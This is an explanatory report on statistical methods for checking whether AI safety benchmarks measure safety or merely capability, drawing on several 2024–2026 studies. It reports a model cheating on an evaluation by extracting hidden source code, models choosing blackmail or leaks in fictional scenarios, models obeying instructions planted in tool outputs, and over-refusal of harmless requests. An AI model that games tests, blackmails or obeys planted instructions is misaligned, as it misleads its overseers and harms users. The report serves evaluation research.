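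A proxy with a partial correlation of 0.33 in a panel of 40 models has a robustness value of 0.29. This means a missing confounder would have to explain 29% of the remaining variance in both the proxy and the target to account for the whole correlation. If it explained all of the target's remaining variance, it would need to explain only 11% of the proxy's. Statistical significance is far more fragile because the result was barely significant to begin with. A confounder that explained about 1.2% of the remaining variance in each would be enough to raise the p-value above 5%.

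Whether 29% is a lot depends on what is missing, which can't be determined from the formula. An analyst can, however, compare a missing variable with one that was measured. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey on the violence in Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable to peace. The attackers struck villagers almost at random but singled out women for sexual violence, so an analyst could argue that no missing variable predicts injury as well as gender does. The method then gives the largest bias that a confounder as strong as gender, or two or three times as strong, could produce. An evaluator of AI models might compare undisclosed safety training with release date in the same way.

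Many researchers make this comparison by inserting the measured variable's own R-squared values into the bias formula. *sensemakr*, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's tutorial for the software that does these calculations, warns that this can greatly understate the bias, because the missing confounder has distorted the measured variable's apparent strength. The software calculates a valid bound instead. The results also cover several confounders acting together and confounders with nonlinear effects, so long as the two shares describe their combined strength.

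Error in the capability score can be treated the same way, because the part of capability that the score misses is a missing confounder. In the reliability example, the partial correlation of 0.28 has a robustness value of 0.25. The missed part of capability explains 35% of the proxy's remaining variance and 16% of the target's, which is exactly enough to produce the false result. A confounder can therefore overturn a finding even if its share of the remaining variance is below the robustness value for either the proxy or the target, but only if its share for the other is above it.

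### Checking against outcomes that should not correlate

Epidemiologists also look for missing confounders with *negative controls*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) defines a negative control outcome as one that the variable under study does not affect, but that shares the confounders that might distort the main result. The analyst repeats the analysis with this control in place of the real outcome. Any association that remains must come from some bias.

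Suppose an honesty benchmark still predicts honest conduct after adjustment for capability, but the evaluator suspects that more carefully trained models do better on both. Formatting mistakes in the same transcripts could serve as a negative control, because careful training should reduce them but honesty should not affect them. If high benchmark scores also predict fewer formatting mistakes after the same adjustment, the adjustment has not removed all the confounding.

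With many controls, an analyst can estimate the usual size of the bias. Bots and colleagues describe a method, first applied to drug safety with sets of 37 and 67 controls, that compares the association being tested with the spread of the false ones. The approach suits language models well because an evaluator can measure dozens of irrelevant behaviours with little effort. If a benchmark correlated at 0.3 with half of those behaviours, a partial correlation of 0.3 with honest conduct would be weak evidence that it measures honesty.

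A control that shows no association is weaker evidence than one that does. With 20 models, an adjusted correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.45 to 0.45. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that two opposite biases can cancel in the control but not in the main analysis, and that a small bias in one may accompany a large bias in the other. A control can also give a false alarm, because error in the capability score would make the benchmark correlate with formatting mistakes even if capability were the only confounder.

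Evaluators can sometimes correct for a missing confounder as well as detect it. *Proximal inference* uses two imperfect indicators of the confounder. Except through the confounder, one is unrelated to the outcome and the other is unrelated to the predictor. Huang and McCartan (2025) describe the calculation in two steps in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*. In the reliability example, the evaluator would need two capability scores with independent errors. They would predict one score from the safety benchmark and the other score, then regress the target on the benchmark and that prediction. The slope on the benchmark would be zero, as it should be, without any assumption about reliability.

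The method assumes that the measures' errors are independent. Two capability scores that both reward familiarity with multiple-choice questions share a source of error, and the safety benchmark may share it too. Huang and McCartan show that the bias from violating this assumption grows with the strength of the unmeasured confounding, so the method is most vulnerable when confounding is strong, which is also when evaluators most need it.

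### Whether to adjust for capability at all

All these methods try to remove more of capability's influence, which is sometimes a mistake because recognising harm takes capability. Someone planning a fraud can split it into steps that each look innocent, and a model that can't connect them will help. If safe conduct means refusing to help with such a plan, capability is a mediator between training and refusal, or simply part of the safety property, rather than an outside influence on it.

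Suppose that models differ in how well they refuse disguised requests mostly because they differ in skill, so that this property correlates at 0.95 with capability. A benchmark that measures the property with a reliability of 0.80 correlates with it at 0.89, but adjusting for capability lowers the correlation to 0.53. The benchmark still measures the property as well as before, but the adjustment has changed the target from refusing disguised requests to whatever makes some models refuse more of them than their skill predicts, such as a stronger disposition to refuse. Models in this panel differ little in that respect, so measurement error makes up a larger share of the remaining variation in benchmark scores.

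A company choosing a model to screen messages for fraud should use the unadjusted score, because a missed fraud does the same damage whether the model lacked skill or caution. If only the adjusted correlation were published, the company would undervalue a good test. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method made models more cautious needs the adjusted score. Publishing both, along with the capability score, lets each of them answer their question.

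Adding control variables indiscriminately can also create or amplify bias, as Cinelli and Hazlett note. Bias can grow when the added variable affects the proxy but not the target, as a model's familiarity with the answer format might. Suppose an unmeasured confounder produces a false slope of 0.10 when the proxy has a variance of 1. If familiarity accounts for half of that variance, controlling for it halves the variance but leaves the false covariance unchanged, so the slope doubles to 0.20. Controlling for format is still right when format affects both the proxy and the target.

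### Selection by discarding runs

Selection can distort a correlation just as a wrong control variable can, and it often happens before anyone fits a regression. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

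| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding runs in which the model cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well on them as on the remaining runs. For example, a model might make ten attempts at a long task, cheating in six, succeeding honestly in one and failing honestly in three. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, so 25% is too high. If it cheats whenever it finds a shortcut, even on tasks it could have done honestly, 10% is too low. Cheating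 is a collider because it depends on both the difficulty of the task and the model's abilities and habits.

Discarding also left GPT-5.6 Sol with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

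Whether cheating counts as failure or success also matters when evaluators use time horizons as a capability score. If it counts as failure, dishonest conduct lowers a model's score, so the score partly reflects the safety property that the evaluator wants to isolate. Adjusting for the score would then remove part of that property from both the proxy and the target. Counting cheating as success avoids this but credits the model with work it did not do. Reporting the adjusted result under both rules at least shows how much the result depends on the choice.

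### Models that are not independent observations

Models from the same developer are not independent observations, although significance tests usually assume they are. The standard correction is the *design effect*, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar test prompts. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

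Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. With groups of 25 and a within-group correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, contains 8,830 responses, but they come from the same 350 prompts put to eight model variants under three conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. Every main effect kept its direction in a test that accounted for the grouping.

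The formula above is for averages. For a correlation between two sets of residuals, ρ is roughly the product of their within-group correlations. Suppose a panel has 20 models, four from each of five developers, and both sets of residuals correlate at 0.7 within a developer. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.49 ≈ 2.5, so the 20 models are equivalent to about eight independent ones. A partial correlation would then have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, instead of 0.46. An evaluator can also adapt the shuffling test by moving each developer's residuals as a block. Five developers allow 120 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Three developers allow only six, so no result could be significant.

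Grouping models by developer is an imperfect way to keep related models together. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models were trained separately or share an ancestor. Its 21 models of one architecture come from a mix of companies and non-profits but form only six family trees. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral AI, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B, though grouping by developer would separate them. Ancestry is a better basis for grouping when it is known.

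Some evidence suggests that models share mistakes regardless of who developed them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. At that correlation, averaging one answer from each of 30 models gives about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

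This kind of resemblance harms a correlation across models when it is uneven, with some models much more similar to each other than to the rest. An error that every model shares raises or lowers all their scores together, so subtracting the panel's mean removes it.

Shared errors matter more when models supply the target labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine judge models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same calculation, adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. A near-unanimous verdict from such a panel may be a shared mistake, and a proxy that makes the same mistake will look accurate.

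### When there are no labels for the target

Often nobody has measured the target at all. An evaluator who wants a detector for deceptive answers may have no transcripts verified as deceptive, and may instead use a stand-in label such as a judge's verdict or the presence of certain phrases. The usual measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance performance.

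Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves that even perfect separation on a proxy label implies nothing about separation on the target without further assumptions. The proof constructs an example for every possible result. Each transcript has a score S drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label is positive whenever S exceeds 0.5, so the score separates the proxy label perfectly. The true label matches the proxy label with probability a, independently of the score, and is its opposite otherwise, where a can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1.

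A truly positive transcript now lies in the upper half of the scores with probability a, and a truly negative one lies in the lower half with probability a. There are two ways for the detector to rank such a pair correctly:

- The positive is in the upper half and the negative in the lower half. This has probability a², and the ranking is always right.
- Both are in the same half. This has probability 2a(1 − a), and the ranking is right half the time.

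The AUC on the target is a² + a(1 − a) = a, so it can take any value in that range while the AUC on the proxy label stays at 1. When a = 0, the detector ranks every pair on the target in the wrong order. To get a target AUC of exactly 1, Xiao uses a different true label, which is positive only when S exceeds 0.75.

This is a worst-case result, and in the construction a low AUC requires a proxy label that is often wrong. When the behaviour is rare, however, even a label that is nearly always right can mislead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the proxy label marks 10 others instead. The proxy and target labels agree on 98% of the transcripts, but a detector that gives the 10 marked transcripts the highest scores and the 10 deceptive ones the lowest has an AUC of 1 on the proxy label and 0 on the target.

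Xiao also restores a guarantee by assuming that truly positive cases and cases the proxy label marks as positive have similar score distributions, and likewise for negatives. If each pair of distributions differs by at most 0.05 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of scores), then the two AUCs differ by at most 0.10. But checking this assumption requires target labels, which the evaluator lacks.

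Partial correlation does not solve this problem. If the evaluator uses the proxy label as the target, adjusting for capability only shows whether the detector predicts the proxy label among equally capable models. A detector and a label that both respond to the same phrases will pass that test even if the phrases have nothing to do with deception.

The evaluator needs both labels on the same transcripts. If the proxy AUC comes from one collection and the target AUC from another, the difference between them reflects both the change of label and the change of transcripts. A modest number of true labels can be enough if the evaluator chooses the transcripts well. A random sample of 200 from the 1,000 above would contain about two deceptive transcripts. Sampling separately from high, middle and low scores would be more likely to find deceptive transcripts that the detector ranks highly. The evaluator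 would then weight the results by the size of each group. The deceptive transcripts that the detector ranks lowest would still be hard to find among hundreds of honest ones.

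## Adjusting safety benchmarks for general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely about two dozen safety benchmarks follow general capability. The study made a capability score usable in practice and showed how often a safety benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as a test of general capability. The language models it tested, such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are now old, so the individual numbers are mainly of historical interest. A 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks went further and adjusted for the capability score.

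### Building the capability score

Ren and colleagues started from the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical questions). They standardised each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. That sum, the first principal component, is the capability score:

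$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

Here z_ij is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and w_j is the benchmark's weight.

The first component captured 70.8% of the total variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models (models without the extra training that turns them into assistants). If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, it would capture only about a twelfth of the variance in a large panel of models. The 70.8% follows almost directly from the benchmarks' average pairwise correlation of 0.675. If every pair correlated at exactly that value, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12 = 70.2%.

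The twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12. The capability score accounts for about 8.5 of that, so its standard deviation is about 2.9. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the average model. Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, scored −7.56, which is 2.6 standard deviations below average. Among the base models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), so adjusting for capability would be almost the same as adjusting for compute in those models.

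### How closely safety benchmarks follow the score

Ren and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always means safer. They report the correlations as percentages, so 78.7% for MT-Bench means 0.787.

Ren and colleagues judged these correlations against two reference points. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 0.815, and the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675. A safety benchmark in that range correlates with capability about as strongly as one capability test does with another. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.40 low.

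| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | A judge model rates its conversation highly | 0.787 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers in blind comparisons | 0.621 |
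| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.373 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
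| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. The study included QuALITY because researchers had used it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were standard measures of alignment in the sense of giving people what they want, and people prefer competent assistants.

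The division between high and low correlations is imprecise, since a correlation of 0.40 across 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.68. Sampling error can easily move CrowS-Pairs or Discrim-Eval across the threshold, but it is much less likely to explain the difference between ETHICS and sycophancy.

Benchmarks that sound similar also correlated very differently with capability. AdvGLUE tests robustness against manipulation by altering language-understanding questions with typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences. Its correlation with capability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the unaltered questions. The alterations made the questions harder but did not noticeably change what they measured. Jailbreak benchmarks also test robustness against manipulation, but all of them correlated negatively with capability.

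### Why this detects confounding without removing it

Ren and colleagues report the correlation between the proxy and the confounder, which is one of the three correlations needed to calculate a partial correlation. They had no independent measurement of how safely the models behaved, so they could not calculate whether any benchmark predicts safe behavior among equally capable models. Capability ranks account for 62% of the variance in MT-Bench ranks (the square of their 0.787 correlation). The remaining 38% might reflect a real difference in how well models follow their users' intentions, or it might be noise.

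A benchmark that correlates negatively with capability can still be confounded by it. The sycophancy benchmark correlates with capability at −0.668. Suppose that more capable models also flatter users more in real conversations, so that candour in use correlates with capability at −0.50. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of (−0.668) × (−0.50) = 0.33 between the benchmark and candour in use, which an evaluator could mistake for evidence that the benchmark works. Ren and colleagues call benchmarks like this one safe from safetywashing, which is right in their sense, because a developer cannot raise the score by training a bigger model. But capability could still explain why the benchmark appears to predict candour.

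Their preferred solution is to design benchmarks that don't reward capability in the first place. The example is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\left[(p_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[p_c(1 - p_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

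The Brier score is the average of (c − p_c)² plus the average of p_c(1 − p_c), where c is the model's confidence and p_c is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has no calibration error, and neither does one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.0475 (lower is better). Across chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.201 when calibration was measured by the square root of the first average alone.

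Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to control for capability instead, but rejected the idea because such norms tend to erode. For example, early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work returned to metrics that didn't. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it gives little help to an evaluator who has to interpret existing benchmarks, and few safety properties can be separated from capability by a formula as neatly as calibration can.

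### Slope, correlation and the choice of models

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the findings on the forum LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why one of the paper's diagrams classifies benchmarks by both their correlation with capability and their slope. In a regression with one predictor, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' standard deviations, so once the correlation is known, the slope only adds information about how widely the scores are spread.

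The spread of benchmark scores matters for safetywashing. Suppose that benchmarks A and B both correlate at 0.8 with capability, but scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on A and 1 point on B. A model one standard deviation more capable than another should score 12 points higher on A, which is worth advertising, but only 0.8 points higher on B, which isn't. Nostalgebraist therefore suggested reporting the correlation and the variance separately, or just the slope, since the slope measures how much a score rises with capability.

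The co-author adamk replied that they had mainly wanted a standardised number comparable across benchmarks, and agreed that variance was the more natural way to describe the point. He thought that if scores barely differ among models of very different capability, a technique aimed at safety will usually, though not always, move the score more than extra capability would. He added that scores can also be close together for reasons unrelated to the benchmark's quality.

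The slope is better for predicting how much a developer could gain by scaling up a model. The correlation is better for checking whether capability explains a benchmark's relation to a target, because the partial correlation depends only on correlations and doesn't change if all the scores are rescaled.

Another commenter, shash42, raised a more damaging objection. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into newer models. A benchmark's correlation with capability could then result from developers' safety practices at the time, and would change when those practices did. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. An author could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training.

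In response, adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the panel of models and said the paper does not claim that they will persist in more capable models or under new training methods. He thought the method made most sense for comparing models trained in similar ways, ideally from one family. Restricting the panel this way is sensible, but it leaves few models to compare, and a later study shows how much a correlation can change when the panel is small.

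### Seven models and eighteen

The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. It used four benchmarks. In R-Judge, the model labels stored records as safe or unsafe, while in the other three it acts as an agent. InjecAgent measures how often the agent ignores malicious instructions planted in tool outputs. AgentHarm gives the agent 44 harmful multi-step tasks. AgentDojo also tests resistance to planted instructions, but only five models completed it, too few to support any conclusion. Eighteen models had scores on all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

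The capability score was simpler than the one from 2024. Wang and colleagues gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and averaged the two standardised results. They did not rely on the developers' published results. Ren and colleagues had listed GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators intended it for research on supervision, and found that its correlation with capability was 0.777.

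The score measures static knowledge and scientific reasoning, not planning or tool use. Resampling the questions hardly changes the ranking of the models, so the choice of questions adds little random error. The larger worry is that a model's skill as an agent may differ from its exam results, in which case adjusting for the score would not remove all of the confounding.

The three main benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the eighteen models (0.89) and the lowest R-Judge specificity (0.04), the share of harmless records a model correctly labels as safe. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent at 0.94 but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm.

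Across eighteen models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of +0.02. Early in the project, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. That seemed plausible because a cautious model might refuse more harmful tasks and also raise more false alarms.

The early result was weaker than it looked, because a rank correlation among seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the eighteen models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as unrelated rankings would. The larger panel is also inconclusive, because its correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

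The same happened to a correlation with capability itself. Among the first nine models, R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85, which would have made it a clear example of a capability test labeled as a safety test. Among twenty models, the correlation was 0.16. The choice of metric mattered as much as the choice of models. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the same twenty models' verdicts, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, because it also depends on how well a model spots unsafe records, and more capable models are better at that.

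### What survived the adjustment

Wang and colleagues compared the safety scores with three outside measures, which served as targets:

- *Task success* is the share of 40 simulated customer-service tasks in a shop that the model completed, from a benchmark called τ²-bench. A safety score has no obvious reason to predict this once capability is accounted for.
- *Misalignment safety* is how often the model avoided blackmail or leaking information in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios.
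- *Jailbreak safety* is how well the model withheld help with 50 forbidden requests, averaged over three published jailbreak templates.

The table shows each measure's raw rank correlation with capability, then the safety scores' rank partial correlations adjusted for capability. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
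| Capability (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | **+0.72** |

AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety, +0.72, is the only one that differs clearly from zero (p = 0.0005 if the models are treated as independent). Because these 19 models came from only eight developers, Wang and colleagues also resampled whole developers, which gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. The correlation is probably real in this panel, but it could be anywhere from modest to nearly perfect.

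The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety survives the adjustment for capability, but capability was never a very likely explanation for it. Capability correlates with jailbreak safety at only 0.08, so it could have contributed at most 0.08 to the raw correlation, even if AgentHarm followed capability perfectly.

Other explanations for the correlation are more serious. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treat the correlation as convergent evidence about harmful compliance, not as evidence of general safety. OpenAI models also graded both tests, and a quirk shared by the graders could raise the correlation. Regrading the jailbreak answers with Google's Gemini gave the tested models almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.98), so OpenAI's and Google's graders would both need to have the quirk.

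Blanket refusal could be another cause, because a model that refuses nearly everything would do well on both tests. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. After adjustment for capability, the rate of these refusals had a correlation of −0.01 with AgentHarm safety across 17 models. This makes blanket refusal a less likely explanation, although a sample that small would miss a moderate effect.

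Missing data weakens the result further. Two models, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, had no usable AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 for every possible pair of missing scores. But if both models had scored 0.90, the developer-resampled interval would include zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

The adjusted correlation with AgentHarm also depended on the number of jailbreak templates. It was +0.50 with a single role-play template and +0.72 with the average of three. Under the single template, half of the 22 models refused every request, so they tied at the maximum score and the test could not rank them. Ties at the maximum hide real differences between models, and adjusting for capability cannot recover them.

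### The limits of finding nothing

None of the safety scores detectably improved predictions of task success once capability was included. This does not establish that the benchmarks measure something other than competence, because 18 models are too few to detect moderate correlations reliably. Wang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if its true size was about 0.62 or more, and they would have missed a true value of 0.4 about two times in three. The intervals are wide, from −0.79 to +0.23 for AgentHarm and from −0.28 to +0.62 for InjecAgent.

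The results for misalignment safety are no firmer. R-Judge's estimate of +0.37 was calculated using specificity, and balanced accuracy gives +0.04 for the same 20 models. On the 18 models with complete data, specificity gives +0.41 and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, gives −0.46. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could have reported that good risk judgment predicts safe conduct, or that it predicts the opposite, depending on the metric. None of the estimates is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues present the whole analysis as exploratory because they planned its later stages after seeing earlier results.

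### When failure counts as safety

AgentHarm's safety score can be higher for a less capable agent. For each harmful task, a grader checks what fraction of a list of criteria the agent fulfilled, and the safety score is one minus the average of these fractions. An agent that fulfils none of the criteria gets the highest safety score for that task, whether it refused or tried and failed because it could not operate the tools. The software records refusals separately but does not use them in the score.

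This makes sense for measuring harm done, because a failed attempt at fraud harms nobody, but it can mislead a developer who wants to know what a model is disposed to do, since the same disposition becomes dangerous once the model's skills improve. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score on AgentHarm but was one of the weakest models in the panel on GPQA, and we can't tell from its AgentHarm score alone how many tasks it refused and how many it tried and failed. Weak models don't always score as safe, though, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and had an AgentHarm safety score of only 0.35.

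Among models that comply with harmful requests, skill therefore lowers the safety score. Adjusting for capability should correct some of this, but only to the extent that exam results reflect skill with tools. A more direct check replaces the safety score with the share of tasks the model refused, as judged by Gemini. This share correlated with the safety score at 0.69. With the replacement, the capability-adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety fell only from +0.72 to +0.67, so failed attempts at harmful tasks do not account for the main finding.

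A related problem with InjecAgent is that weaker models often produce output the scoring program cannot read. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 answers were valid. The model resisted the attack in 32% of those, but its score would be 12% if invalid answers counted as successful attacks and 74% if they counted as safe. The share of valid answers correlated with capability at 0.55, so dropping invalid answers removes more data from weak models than from strong ones. The adjusted correlations kept their signs under all three ways of treating invalid answers, though the correlation with task success ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

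Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, dealt with this by separating failed attacks in which the model refused from those in which it gave an irrelevant or incoherent reply. They tested ten leading international models and 27 models built for particular countries, using jailbreak prompts about crimes and conflicts specific to ten countries, written in each country's main language.

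| Local model | Attack succeeded | Refused | Irrelevant or incoherent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 62.9% |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2% | 3.1% | 72.7% |
| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7% | 63.7% | 1.6% |

CroissantLLM had a far lower attack success rate than Sarvam-105B, but it also refused less than half as often. CroissantLLM's figures exclude 100 of its 450 replies, nearly all because the prompt was too long for the model. Of the seven local models with the lowest attack success rates, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. The leading international models almost never gave such replies, so for them a low attack success rate mostly does mean refusal.

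### The same models in ten languages

Choi and colleagues also tested whether general ability explains which models resist attacks. They gave the ten international models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in all ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, MMLU accuracy correlated with attack success at −0.47, so attacks worked less often where general ability was higher.

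They then subtracted each model's average and each language's average from every score and added back the overall average. For example, 63.8% of the Arabic attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. The model's average over all languages was 47.1%, the average of all models in Arabic was 57.0%, and the overall average was 44.8%. Its residual is 63.8 − 47.1 − 57.0 + 44.8 = 4.5, so it was 4.5 points more vulnerable in Arabic than its general vulnerability and the difficulty of the Arabic prompts would predict. After this adjustment, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and attack success was −0.03.

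The results for cultural sensitivity were different. This part of the benchmark gives a model an ordinary request that contains a cultural mistake as a minor detail, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, and the model passes if it points out the mistake. The correlation with MMLU accuracy fell from +0.84 to +0.23. If the residuals were independent, +0.23 would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

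General ability is a poor explanation for differences between countries. On average, the models' MMLU accuracy was almost the same in Turkish (84.5%) and Korean (84.4%), but attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time in Turkish and 52.8% in Korean. Each country had its own prompts, so the gap may reflect the language, the country or the quality of the attacks.

The adjusted figure of −0.03 measures only whether a model resists jailbreaks better in the languages where it is unusually competent. It doesn't prove that capability has no bearing on resistance, because removing each model's average also removes every stable difference between models. Those differences are large, with attacks succeeding 2.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% of the time against Mistral Large 3. It remains unclear whether the more capable models are safer because of their capability or because their developers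 also invested more in safety training. Choi and colleagues claim only that general language ability alone does not explain the differences in safety.

The narrower question may not have a firm answer either. Average accuracy differed by less than five points between the best and worst languages, and a single score of 86% on 500 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Once the averages are removed, much of the remaining variation in the MMLU scores may be noise, which would pull any correlation towards zero.

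### Newer models and a changing sign

The models in the agent-safety audit date from 2024 and 2025, so its correlations may not hold for current models. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this in July 2026 by adding 20 models, for a total of 41 from twelve developers. They ran the new models on the capability, misalignment and jailbreak tests but not on InjecAgent or AgentHarm, so nobody has checked whether AgentHarm's correlation of +0.72 holds beyond the original panel.

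Adding the new models weakened the correlation between capability and misalignment safety from −0.44 to −0.16. The correlation was +0.54 among the first six models added and +0.01 among the next thirteen. The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change was statistically significant, but an evaluator who had used the original panel to adjust for capability would have corrected for a relation that may not exist in newer models.

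Capability also seems to relate to safety differently at different developers. Misalignment safety rose with capability among five Anthropic models (+0.71) and eight OpenAI models (+0.59), and fell among five Qwen models (−0.90) and four Mistral models (−1.00). With so few models per developer, any of these results could be partly luck. Partialling out capability fits a single line through all the models. If the differences between developers are real, that line describes no developer well, and the residuals still contain some of capability's influence. Models with similar capability scores also differed a great deal in safety. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaking in 19% of scenario decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and o3-mini in 99%.

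The three studies suggest that the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance has changed from negative to positive. In the models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024, the correlations for three kinds of jailbreak ranged from −0.28 to −0.43. Wang and colleagues found +0.08 and then +0.34, and the unadjusted figure from Choi and colleagues corresponds to +0.47. The attacks and models differ too much to treat these numbers as a time series, but they fit shash42's argument that such correlations reflect what developers were doing at the time. They are also a good reason to recalculate the correlation for every new panel.

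### Whether safety benchmarks share a target

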